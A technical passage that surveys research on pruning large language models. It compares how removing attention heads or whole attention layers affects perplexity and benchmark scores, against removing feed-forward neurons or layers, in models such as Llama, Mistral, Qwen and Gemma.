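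Mugnaini, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLMs with AMP*, removed a larger share of the same model, 30%. In one version they took all of it from attention, which meant removing 30 of the 32 heads in every layer. In another they removed only feed-forward neurons. They then fine-tuned each pruned model and tested it on five sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning and school science. The model with fewer heads averaged 37.6%, barely above the 35% expected from guessing. The model with fewer neurons averaged 56.9%, compared with 69.0% for the intact model.

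Fine-tuning did not restore the performance of the model with two heads per layer. Brief retraining can often repair a simple mismatch in the size of later layers' inputs, so such a mismatch is less likely to be the cause. But this result doesn't show that the 30 removed heads held content, because the two remaining heads may be too few to carry information between words.

When Mugnaini and colleagues took the 30% from both attention and feed-forward parameters, removing just under a third of the heads and of the neurons in every layer, the average was 61.0%, four points higher than when they removed neurons alone. So removing a moderate share of the heads lowered the average less than removing the extra neurons needed to reach 30% without cutting any heads.

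Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, using Google's Gemma-3-4B. A 12.5% cut removes either 4 whole blocks or 23 of the model's 34 attention layers. Removing the four blocks takes out 12% of the attention layers and 12% of the feed-forward layers, while removing only attention layers takes out 68% of them. They ranked both blocks and attention layers by how much attention their heads place on the first token, and found that removing the 23 attention layers was far more damaging.

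When Sok and colleagues used the same ranking to prune individual heads from Gemma-3-4B at a ratio of 12.5%, perplexity rose only from 10.21 to 11.27. The damage from removing 23 attention layers therefore can't be a fixed amount per parameter that applies to every head.

### The same share of each part

Removing the same percentage of parameters from the attention and feed-forward layers avoids comparing the effect of removing most of the attention layers with that of removing a small part of the feed-forward layers. *Probe Pruning* (Le, Diao and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-2-7B. For each batch of text, the method first runs a small sample through part of the model to estimate which heads or neurons matter for that text, then removes the others. It leaves the first three blocks whole because pruning them does too much damage.

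The table gives their results on WikiText-2, where the intact model had a perplexity of 6.0. The last two columns show the rise in loss, in nats, per percent of the whole model removed, calculated from the perplexities.

| Removed | Share of the whole model | Perplexity | Rise in loss | Rise per 1% of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of attention | 7% | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 20% of feed-forward | 13% | 7.2 | 0.18 | 0.014 |
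| 40% of attention | 14% | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.036 |
| 40% of feed-forward | 25% | 10.1 | 0.52 | 0.021 |
| 60% of attention | 21% | 33.5 | 1.72 | 0.082 |
| 60% of feed-forward | 39% | 21.1 | 1.26 | 0.032 |

Removing 20% of the feed-forward layers raises perplexity slightly more than removing 20% of the attention layers. At 40% the increases are the same, and at 60% removing attention raises perplexity clearly more. Per parameter removed, attention has the larger effect at all three levels, from roughly 1.3 times as large at 20% to 2.5 times at 60%. The perplexities at 20% are so close to 6.0 that rounding could noticeably change the 1.3 ratio.

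The loss rises faster as more attention heads are removed. Le and colleagues describe the heads as reaching saturation. One likely reason is that larger cuts also remove the heads that could have compensated for the first ones removed. If each head stored its own set of facts, and every set was needed equally often, the loss would rise more nearly in proportion to the number of heads removed.

The result at 40% also depends on how the heads are chosen. Le and colleagues tested three scoring rules that select what to remove once, from sample text, and keep that selection for all later text. With these fixed rules, removing 40% of attention gave perplexities from 15.4 to 21.1, compared with 10.0 when the selection changed with each batch. Removing 40% of the feed-forward neurons gave about 11 under all three fixed rules. An experimenter using only a fixed rule would therefore have concluded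 that removing 40% of attention raises perplexity much more than removing 40% of the feed-forward neurons, but there is almost no difference when the selection changes with each batch.

In OPT-13B, which Meta released in 2022, the order is reversed, with feed-forward removal doing more damage. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.6. Under the three fixed rules, removing 40% of attention left it between 11.6 and 13.2, while removing 40% of the feed-forward neurons raised it to between 25.1 and 27.5. OPT has twice as many feed-forward parameters as attention parameters, but even per parameter removed, the feed-forward cut raised the loss more than three times as much under the rule that Le and colleagues favour.

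GPT-2 small behaved the same way in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's study, where removing heads chosen by the size of their weights harmed the model less than removing neurons, even per parameter. GPT-2 and OPT are older models with ungated feed-forward layers, and they were trained on much less text than Llama-2 or Qwen3. Any of these differences might explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, it would be strange to conclude from the reversal that attention holds the specific information in Llama and the feed-forward layers hold it in OPT.

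### Dividing one cut between heads and neurons

People who shrink a model by removing parameters need to decide how many to take from the attention layers and how many from the feed-forward layers. The more parameters a layer type has lost, the more damage each further removal does, so it is usually best to remove some of both. At the best split, removing a few more attention parameters would do as much damage as removing the same number of feed-forward parameters.

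Le and colleagues compared two settings of FLAP, an earlier pruning method, that differ in how strongly they protect attention. With a pruning target of 20% in Llama-2-7B, the more protective setting removed 0.6% of attention parameters and 30.8% of feed-forward parameters, and perplexity was 9.1. The other setting removed 17.8% of attention parameters and 21.3% of feed-forward parameters, and perplexity was 10.3. In Llama-2-13B, however, removing no attention parameters gave a perplexity of 7.7, slightly worse than the 7.5 from removing 24.7% of attention parameters and 18.0% of feed-forward parameters.

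Muñoz and colleagues experimented to find how to divide a 22% cut to Llama-2-7B among different components. They made 44% of the cut by removing whole layers, 52% by removing neurons and 4% by removing individual attention heads. Perplexity kept rising as they raised the heads' share from zero to 25%, and it rose faster once the share passed 5%.

Most of the whole layers that the method removed were attention layers, mainly in the second half of the model, so the 4% does not show that the model needs nearly all of its attention. The model could lose several complete attention layers there before trimming the remaining heads substantially hurt performance.

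#### A formula for the ratio

In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive the division from a simple model of a transformer. They measure the influence of a head or a neuron by the expected squared size of everything it adds to the residual stream over a text of *L* tokens. They treat the entries of the output matrices as random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma_W^2$.

A neuron with activation $n_t$ at token *t* adds $n_t$ times its row of output weights, which has *d* entries. If the average squared activation is $\sigma_\phi^2$, each entry contributes $\sigma_\phi^2\sigma_W^2$ at each token, so

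$$I_{\text{neuron}} = L\,d\,\sigma_\phi^2\,\sigma_W^2$$

A head first forms a weighted average of values, $h_t=\sum_j a_{t,j}v_j$, and then multiplies it by its output matrix. If the values at different positions are independent and each of their $d_h$ entries has variance $\sigma_V^2$, the expected squared size of the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_t\rVert^2 = d_h\,\sigma_V^2\,s, \qquad s=\sum_j a_{t,j}^2$$

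The number *s* measures how concentrated the attention is. It is 1 if the head attends to a single token and 1/*L* if it attends equally to all of them. For the invented weights in the "capital of France" example (0.04, 0.11, 0.04, 0.78 and 0.04), it is about 0.63. Multiplying by the random output matrix gives each of the *d* entries an expected square of $\sigma_W^2$ times this size. Over *L* tokens, that makes

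$$I_{\text{head}} = s\,L\,d\,d_h\,\sigma_W^2\,\sigma_V^2$$

Dividing one influence by the other leaves $s\,d_h\,\sigma_V^2/\sigma_\phi^2$. A head has far more parameters than a neuron, so Ai and colleagues divide each influence by the number of parameters. In the simplest case, where every head has its own keys and values, a head has $4dd_h$ parameters and a gated neuron has $3d$. The ratio of influence per parameter is then

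$$\gamma=\frac{I_{\text{head}}/(4dd_h)}{I_{\text{neuron}}/(3d)}=\frac{3}{4}\,s\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_\phi^2}$$

When we compare influence per parameter, the widths cancel, so a head has more influence than a neuron if the head's attention is concentrated and its values are large compared with the neuron's typical activation.

Ai and colleagues adjust the formula for Llama-3.1-8B, in which groups of heads share keys and values. Using variances measured in the trained model, they obtain γ ≈ 3.36. They don't list those variances, but when they tried a range of ratios, 3.0 worked best, which is close to the calculated value.

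The ratio then fixes the division. Let *A* and *F* be the numbers of attention and feed-forward parameters, and let *v* be the target share to remove from the two together. The feed-forward layers should lose γ times as large a fraction as the attention layers, so

$$v_A=\frac{v\,(A+F)}{A+\gamma F}, \qquad v_F=\gamma\,v_A$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 1.34 billion attention parameters and 5.64 billion feed-forward parameters. For a target of 20%,

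$$v_A=\frac{0.2\times 6.98}{1.34+3.36\times 5.64}\approx 0.069, \qquad v_F\approx 3.36\times 0.069\approx 0.231$$

The method therefore removes about 7% of the attention parameters and 23% of the feed-forward parameters. Only about 0.09 billion of the 1.40 billion removed parameters come from attention.

Ai and colleagues tested the ratio with a target of 50%, which meant removing about 17% of the attention parameters and 58% of the feed-forward parameters. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.5 to 48.9. When they dropped the ratio and aimed to remove half of each part, it rose to 102.0. The gap was about the same on two other sets of text, so the ratio helps. Other choices mattered too. Perplexity was 72.3 when they kept the ratio but did not select the sample text used to score the heads and neurons.

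The ratio differs widely between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula gives 10.11. Perplexity was 77.0 with that ratio, 268.7 with a ratio of 3 and 686.3 with equal fractions. No ratio was clearly best, since a ratio of 15 gave 102.0 and a ratio of 20 gave 76.7.

### How often the model uses a parameter

Ai and colleagues derive a higher influence for attention parameters from output matrices filled with random numbers, which contain no facts. The variances were measured in a trained model, but the formula uses only the sizes of activations and the concentration of attention, not which associations the weights hold. So γ should be large if attention parameters contribute more to processing each token, whether or not they store anything specific.

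Ai and colleagues also don't treat the ratio as evidence that attention stores more. One reason they give for treating the two parts differently is theoretical work in which feed-forward layers store facts more efficiently than attention heads.

The performance lost per parameter removed is better evidence of how much of a component contributes to a typical prediction. Lim and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward neuron in Qwen3-14B contributes to its layer's output on mathematics problems. The top 38.2% of neurons accounted for 89.4% of the total. Most neurons therefore contributed little on this text, and a pruning method can remove many of them with little loss of performance.

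Neurons that contribute little on one kind of text may be essential on another. In a larger cut of 2.3 billion feed-forward parameters, Lim and colleagues used the model's activity on sample text to choose which neurons to remove. When the sample was the model's own solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy on the mathematics and science tests was 57.1%. When it was the same amount of Wikipedia text, average accuracy was 10.0%, and the model solved none of the mathematics problems. The cut based on Wikipedia removed neurons that seemed unimportant on that text but were necessary for long solutions.

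Rarely needed facts are an extreme case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of feed-forward parameters holds a fact that matters for one token in 10,000, and that losing it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. Removing the group raises the average loss by 0.0005 nats. Now suppose an equally large group of attention parameters holds no facts but improves the prediction of every token by 0.01 nats. Removing this group raises the average loss 20 times as much, although only the feed-forward group stored a fact.

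A fluent answer from a pruned model can hide this kind of loss. Ai and colleagues used their method to remove 20% of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly from the feed-forward layers, then asked the model who lives in the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. It correctly named the emperor of Japan, in good English, but added that he was "the only living monarch in the world." Intact models make such mistakes too, so this one answer is weak evidence that pruning caused the error.

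If attention layers stored a large amount of specific information, removing attention should hurt performance on questions that require knowledge at least as much as on questions about text in the prompt. Le and colleagues' results on individual tests allow a rough comparison between removing attention and removing a nearly equal number of feed-forward parameters. Removing 40% of attention from Llama-2-7B removes 14% of the model's parameters, and removing 20% of the feed-forward neurons removes 13%.

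| Test | What it asks | Intact | Less attention | Less feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns a sentence refers to | 67.7 | 58.4 | 67.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74.6 | 65.3 | 68.4 |
| HellaSwag | How a described scene continues | 75.0 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 42.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 67.3 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
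| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts | 42.6 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday practical knowledge | 77.9 | 77.2 | 77.7 |

The attention cut does more damage than the feed-forward cut on every test, consistent with its higher perplexity (10.0 against 7.2). Accuracy falls by 9.3 points on both WinoGrande and BoolQ, which require the model to relate parts of the text to each other, but by 0.7 to 4.6 points on the four tests of general knowledge.

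WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge are the fairest two benchmarks to compare, because the intact model scores 17.7 points above guessing on each. Removing 40% of the model's attention cuts that margin by about half on WinoGrande and about a quarter on ARC-Challenge. Even the smaller loss on ARC-Challenge may not come from missing science facts, since the model also has to connect the words of a question before it can use the facts it stores.

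## Removing whole attention layers

Many researchers compare attention and feed-forward layers by removing equal numbers of layers rather than equal numbers of parameters. For example, they remove eight whole attention layers from one copy of a model and eight whole feed-forward layers from another. The ranking is then usually the reverse of the one by parameters, with the model's performance falling less when the attention layers are removed.

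### A score for how much a layer changes the stream

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind, and they published an updated version in 2026 as *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*. They remove the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least. If *X* is the stream vector at one position before an attention layer and *Y* is the vector after it, the layer's similarity score is

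$$S=1-\cos(X,Y)=1-\frac{X\cdot Y}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert},\qquad Y=X+\text{Attention}(\text{norm}(X))$$

averaged over the tokens of a sample text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a score near 0 means that the layer barely turns the stream. *Y* includes *X* because a model that skips the layer passes *X* on where it would have passed *Y*. Feed-forward layers get a score in the same way.

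He and colleagues run sample text through the intact model, score every layer of one kind, and delete the lowest-scoring layers all at once, along with the normalisation that precedes each. They do not retrain the model.

A low score does not always mean a small output. Saikumar and Varghese show that an output *u* at right angles to the stream gives a score of about

$$S\approx\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

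An output a fifth as long as the stream scores only 0.02. An output that points in the same direction as the stream scores zero whatever its length, even though it lengthens the stream and so reduces the effect of everything later layers add.

### Eight attention layers against eight feed-forward layers

He and colleagues tested the pruned models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

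| Removed | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | Llama-2-13B (40 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| 4 attention layers | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 68.1 |
| 4 feed-forward layers | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 53.4 | 61.9 |
| 4 whole blocks | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| 8 whole blocks | 58.6 | 60.7 |

Removing eight attention layers from Mistral-7B lowers its score by half a point, while removing eight feed-forward layers lowers it by 16.9 points. If the drop in score measured how much information the removed layers store, this table would imply that the feed-forward layers hold nearly everything, the opposite of what the equal-parameter cuts suggested.

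The results for whole blocks also give reason to doubt that conclusion. Removing eight blocks from Mistral-7B removes eight feed-forward layers and eight attention layers, yet accuracy is 58.6%, five points higher than after removing eight feed-forward layers alone. The procedure may pick different depths in the two cases, but it would still be odd if removing more weights left more stored knowledge. A likelier explanation is that an attention layer without its feed-forward layer gives later layers an input they can't use well, while removing both leaves their input closer to normal.

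A simple loss of knowledge doesn't explain the results on individual tests either. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and HellaSwag requires choosing how an everyday scene continues. Removing eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 62.5% to 53.3%, but its HellaSwag accuracy fell from 83.2% to 33.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Llama-2-70B, which has 80 blocks, removing 16 feed-forward layers left MMLU accuracy at 69.1%, compared with 68.5% for the intact model, but lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage from 83.8% to 53.6%. The passage contains the information needed to answer those questions, so if removing the layers had mainly destroyed facts, accuracy should have fallen more on MMLU than on the reading test.

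### Where attention stops being cheap

Removing attention layers barely lowers a model's test scores until too many are gone. Llama-3-8B has 32 attention layers, and He and colleagues report that it averages 67.6% over four tests when intact, 67.4% without 8 of them and 65.8% without 12. The average then drops to 55.4% without 16 and 38.6% without 20, when guessing would give about 31%. Larger models can lose more layers before their scores drop. Llama-3-70B, which has 80 attention layers, averaged 75.1% intact, 75.2% without 32 and 71.0% without 48.

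Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *BlockPruner*, found the same bend in performance using a different method to choose which layers to delete. Their method removes each remaining layer in turn, measures the perplexity, deletes the layer whose absence raises it least, and repeats the process on the smaller model. When they restricted the method to only attention layers or only feed-forward layers in Llama-2 models, deleting attention did less damage until the cut reached about 17% of the model's parameters. Past that point, performance fell sharply. In Llama-2-7B, 17% of the parameters is about 17 of the 32 attention layers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the method deletes the redundant attention layers first, until only the crucial ones remain.

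Repeating the measurement after every deletion can make a large difference. For this comparison, the method could delete both kinds of layer, and it removed between a fifth and a quarter of each model. Qwen1.5-14B averaged 60.5% with repeated measurement and 40.8% when all the layers were ranked once and the least important were deleted together. Llama-2-7B scored only about four points lower with the single ranking. A layer can look unimportant because another one does similar work, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and a single ranking may then mark both for deletion.

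The cuts to Vicuna-7B showed that which attention layers are removed matters even more than how many. The choice of layers makes an even bigger difference in Vicuna-13B, which has 40 blocks and a perplexity of about 6 on WikiText-2. When Saikumar and Varghese removed ten of its attention layers, perplexity was 6.39 if they chose the layers by similarity score and 588 if they chose at random. If every attention layer held its own portion of the model's knowledge, removing any ten should raise perplexity by roughly the same amount.

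Their own method, GatePrune, gave 6.47 on the same model without running any text at all. It multiplies a layer's query and key matrices and takes the overall size of the product:

$$m=\lVert W_QW_K^{\top}\rVert_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{r,c}(W_QW_K^{\top})_{rc}^2}$$

Every score that the softmax receives is at most a constant times *m*, so a small *m* forces the scores close to zero and the attention weights close to equal, and the layer can't pick out one word from the others. Saikumar and Varghese removed each of LLaMA-13B's 40 attention layers alone and found a correlation of 0.85 between the ranking of layers by *m* and their ranking by how much perplexity rose. *m* therefore predicts the effect of removing a layer quite well, even though it leaves out the value and output matrices, where an attention layer would keep any stored associations.

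#### Both rankings in one model

The turning point explains why comparisons by layer and by parameter disagree. In Mistral-7B, an attention layer has about 42 million parameters and a feed-forward layer about 176 million. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) also removed attention layers by similarity score. Removing 16, the most they tried, lowered the average score from 70.2% to 52.9%. The next table combines that result with the losses He and colleagues measured. Seven of the eight tests are the same in both studies.

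| Removed from Mistral-7B | Parameters removed | Points lost | Points lost per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attention layers | 0.34 billion | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 attention layers | 0.50 billion | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 16 attention layers | 0.67 billion | 17.3 | 26 |
| 4 feed-forward layers | 0.70 billion | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 1.41 billion | 16.9 | 12 |

Removing attention layers loses fewer points than removing the same number of feed-forward layers, at every number tested for both. When the comparison is by parameters removed, attention layers lose fewer points at first but many more later. Sixteen attention layers have nearly the same number of parameters as four feed-forward layers, but removing them loses five times as many points. Most of that loss comes from going from 12 to 16 removed attention layers, which removes only another 0.17 billion parameters and loses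 about 14 points.

Many of the model's attention layers are therefore dispensable, but others are essential. The harshest equal-parameter cuts, in Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, removed well over half of the attention, which is past the point where further cuts become much more damaging. Narrowing every attention layer also removes as much from the essential layers as from the dispensable ones, so it does damage sooner than deleting entire dispensable layers.

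He et al. found a similar boundary when they ranked attention and feed-forward layers in one list and deleted those with the lowest scores. The method removed more than 14 of Mistral-7B's 32 attention layers, and more than 18 of Llama-2-13B's 40, before it removed any feed-forward layers.

Llama-3-70B scored 78.7% on MMLU intact and 78.6% with 32 of its attention layers removed, so those layers can't have been the only place where the model stored the knowledge that MMLU tests. Layers whose removal does lower the score are harder to interpret, because a model that can't move information between words will fail the exam whatever it has stored.

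### Why so many attention layers are spare

The weights of an attention head must add up to one at every position. A head that looks for something the current text doesn't contain still has to put its attention somewhere, and in many models it goes to the first token, usually a special marker that begins every text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Sok and colleagues measure how strongly a head uses it with a sink score, the average weight on the first token over a text of *T* tokens:

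$$\text{sink score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i,1}$$

The first position can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text that starts with the marker. A head with a sink score of 0.9 puts, on average, nine tenths of its attention weight on that vector. The head therefore adds a nearly constant vector to the stream, which contains little information about the text.

Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each altered model on MMLU. In all three, removing a head with a high sink score changed accuracy little. Removing a head with a low sink score had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy noticeably, especially in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads while the other two have more than 1,000 each. High sink scores are most common in the deeper layers, which are also the first to be deleted when layers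 are chosen by similarity score.

The early layers follow this pattern less closely. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, removing early heads did little harm even though their sink scores were low. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had high sink scores, but removing their heads sometimes did harm.

Removing many heads together is a harder test. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, removing the heads with the highest sink scores lowered Gemma-3-4B's average on multiple-choice tests from 64.8% to 64.1%, while choosing heads by the size of weights and activations lowered it to 59.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, choosing by sink score left the model worse at predicting text than the other method did, but more accurate at answering questions. Perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55 with sink scores and to 10.75 with the other method, while average accuracy was 63.1% and 57.2%, respectively.

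Sok and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with a marker as the first token did much worse when researchers left it out. Many heads rely on the marker as a place to direct attention harmlessly, and without it their attention has to fall on real words.

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) explains the spare layers differently. Liu and Liu prove that if the vectors at all positions point in nearly the same direction, every query gives nearly the same score to every key, and the head averages the values. They argue that this happens in deep layers. Saikumar and Varghese likewise expect near-equal weights where *m* is small. A head can't spread its attention evenly and also put most of it on the first token, so this explanation and the sink explanation can't both describe the same head. Sok and colleagues measured the attention weights in three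 recent models, so the sink is the better-supported explanation there. Under either explanation, the head doesn't select anything relevant to the current word.

#### Predicting what attention will add

Some attention layers may be spare because their output repeats what the stream already contains. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Learning to Forget Attention*, tested this with a linear probe, a single matrix trained to predict an attention layer's output at a position from the stream vector at that same position. If *a* is the real output and *â* the prediction, they define redundancy as

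$$R=1-\frac{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

A redundancy of 1 means a perfect prediction. Redundancy averaged 0.84 in GPT-2 Small and 0.92 in GPT-2 Medium, with middle layers between 0.97 and 0.99. It was above 0.8 in 34% of heads and below 0.5 in 25%. Shihab and colleagues describe the heads below 0.5 as retrieving something new. When they trained GPT-2 from scratch, redundancy rose from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000.

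He and colleagues also measured similarity scores in copies of MAP-Neo-7B saved at different stages of training. The attention layers' scores were low from the start and changed slowly, while the feed-forward layers' scores gradually rose. This is consistent with the model storing more and more knowledge in its feed-forward layers, but the scores would also rise if those layers developed other functions during training.

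High redundancy in this sense doesn't make a layer safe to remove. An output that is large and constant is perfectly predictable, and later layers may still depend on it. The natural test is to put the prediction in the layer's place, and Erdogan and colleagues did so in Mistral-7B. From sample text they calculate the matrix *W* and the constant *b* that best reproduce an attention layer's output *Y* from its input *X*:

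$$\hat Y=WX+b,\qquad W=C_{YX}C_{XX}^{-1},\qquad b=\mathbb{E}[Y]-W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

Here $C_{XX}$ is the covariance of the input and $C_{YX}$ the covariance between output and input. They replace the layers for which this works best. The replacement acts on each position separately, so it can't use information from other words.

| Attention layers changed | Method | Average | Yes-or-no reading | MMLU |
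|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2 | 83.8 | 65.3 |
| 8 | Removed | 69.4 | 82.6 | 62.0 |
| 8 | Linear replacement | 70.0 | 83.6 | 62.4 |
| 12 | Removed | 66.5 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| 12 | Linear replacement | 68.3 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| 16 | Removed | 52.9 | 49.8 | 24.9 |
| 16 | Linear replacement | 58.8 | 76.7 | 33.0 |

With 16 layers changed, the replacement recovers about a third of the average loss, but 27 of the 34 points lost on the yes-or-no questions. The replacement doesn't restore those layers' ability to carry information between words, so removing them must have lowered accuracy on that test largely in some other way, probably by leaving out a steady contribution that later layers depend on. The two methods choose layers by different rules, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

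On MMLU the replacement recovers only 8 of 40 points. The missing layers may have been needed to match answer letters to options, rather than to store the exam knowledge. With the same 16 layers removed, the model scored at the level of guessing on MMLU but still answered 41.4% of the harder school science questions correctly (54.2% intact). MMLU usually has the model name the letter of an answer, so the model must connect each letter with an option in the prompt. Without that connection, it would score no better than guessing even if it still knew every answer.

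### Models that need their attention layers

The usual ranking does not hold for the language models that search engines use to turn each query and document into a single vector for comparison. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) used similarity scores to remove layers from E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B trained for search. They tested the reduced model on 13 collections, using a 0 to 100 scale on which scores are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

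| Removed | E5-Mistral, pruned as it is | Mistral-7B, pruned and then trained for search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention layers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 attention layers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 feed-forward layers | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 16 whole blocks | 12.9 | 52.6 |

With 16 of its attention layers removed, E5-Mistral can no longer find relevant documents at all. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a search model has to gather the meaning of the entire text into one vector, while a model that predicts the next word can often rely on the last few words.

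When Lei and colleagues removed 16 attention layers from the ordinary Mistral-7B and then trained it for search, it scored 53.7 (last column), only 1.6 points below the model that had lost 16 feed-forward layers. The 16 attention layers therefore probably contained nothing irreplaceable. The training used search queries paired with passages, and it may have taught the remaining layers to do the gathering that the removed layers had done. Without this training, removing 16 whole blocks also did less harm than removing 16 attention layers alone, which again suggests a mismatch between the layers that remain.

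### What multiple-choice scores miss

Accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, one at a time in order of similarity score, and tested them on eight sets of questions. Besides accuracy they measured calibration, which is good when answers that a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

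$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the *n* answers fall in bin *b*. A model that is 90% confident throughout and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2.

Tropeano and colleagues also tested explanations from two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimate how much each word of the input influenced an answer. They deleted the words with the highest estimates and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. Then they kept only those words and recorded the drop again. If an explanation is faithful, confidence should fall a lot when the important words are deleted and only a little when they are all that remains.

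The pruned models often kept their accuracy while calibration and faithfulness got worse, and both could vary widely depending on which layer was removed. Accuracy sometimes rose. Removing one attention layer from Llama-2-7B raised its accuracy on film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%. The removal more likely shifted the balance between the words "positive" and "negative" than deleted misinformation about films. Such a shift can change many answers when the model is close to undecided.

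Removing attention layers can affect perplexity much more than accuracy. When Saikumar and Varghese removed 16 of the 40 attention layers from LLaMA-13B, average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but perplexity rose from 5.10 to 6.93, a 0.31-nat increase in loss. A spare layer is one that can be removed with little effect on a given test, but it may still contribute to the model's predictions.

Written answers suffer more than multiple-choice scores, as in the tests by Song and colleagues. In a later paper, *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight layers of either kind from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions.

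| Test | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| School mathematics problems | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Questions about stories | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Factual questions | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Average of the five written tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

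Removing the attention layers did not lower multiple-choice scores, but it lowered the average score on written answers by about two fifths. Removing the feed-forward layers again did more damage, leaving almost nothing of that average. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct failed with just eight attention layers removed. Given a simple arithmetic question about selling hair clips, it began a sentence normally and then produced a long string of digits. With four removed, it still answered correctly.

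He et al. attribute the greater damage to written answers than to multiple-choice scores to the softmax, the last step of the computation. Removing a layer changes the direction of the stream and of the logits only slightly, but the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. If the gap between two tokens' logits changes by 1, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of about 2.7. A multiple-choice question compares a few options once, and their order usually stays the same. In a written answer, the model must pick the right token from the whole vocabulary at every step, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. In a hypothetical example, if a damaged model has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, only about 13% of its 200-token solutions will avoid one.

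The results in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also fit this. Removing even one block could sharply lower mathematics and programming scores while doing little harm to news summaries.

Liu and Liu come close to separating reading from storage in such tests. Their method deletes only the queries and keys of the highest attention layers and keeps the value and output matrices, so each position reads only from itself:

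$$H \leftarrow H+\alpha\,HW_VW_O$$

where *H* holds the stream vectors and α is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose for each layer to keep perplexity low. In Llama-3.1-8B they treated eight layers this way. The average on five tests with written answers fell from 43.1% to 31.1%. Trivia accuracy fell from 70.6% to 61.5%, and accuracy on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 62.9% to 34.5%. All the output-value matrices were still in place, so the cut did not erase any associations in them. A head that can't attend to "France" also can't apply an association to it, however, so the result doesn't show whether those matrices held facts. It does show that a model can lose trivia answers when researchers delete only the machinery for looking at other words.

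A model that writes a wrong answer after pruning can still rank the right one highly. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half of the individual weights from Qwen3-8B, rather than whole layers. They compared its answers before and after on questions in several languages, using only those the intact model could answer both in writing and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model could no longer write the right answer to 28% of these questions but still chose it from the list. For that 28%, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among about 152,000 tokens.

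The pruned model often recovered the lost answers when Wen and colleagues let it try several times. On a smaller set of questions, the share it got right with its single most likely answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8% after pruning, but the share with at least one right answer in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt also cut the gap in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Recovery was much rarer in Bengali and Telugu, where ten attempts produced a right answer for only 12% of the failures, so pruning may have actually removed some of those answers.

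## Attention as the only route between words

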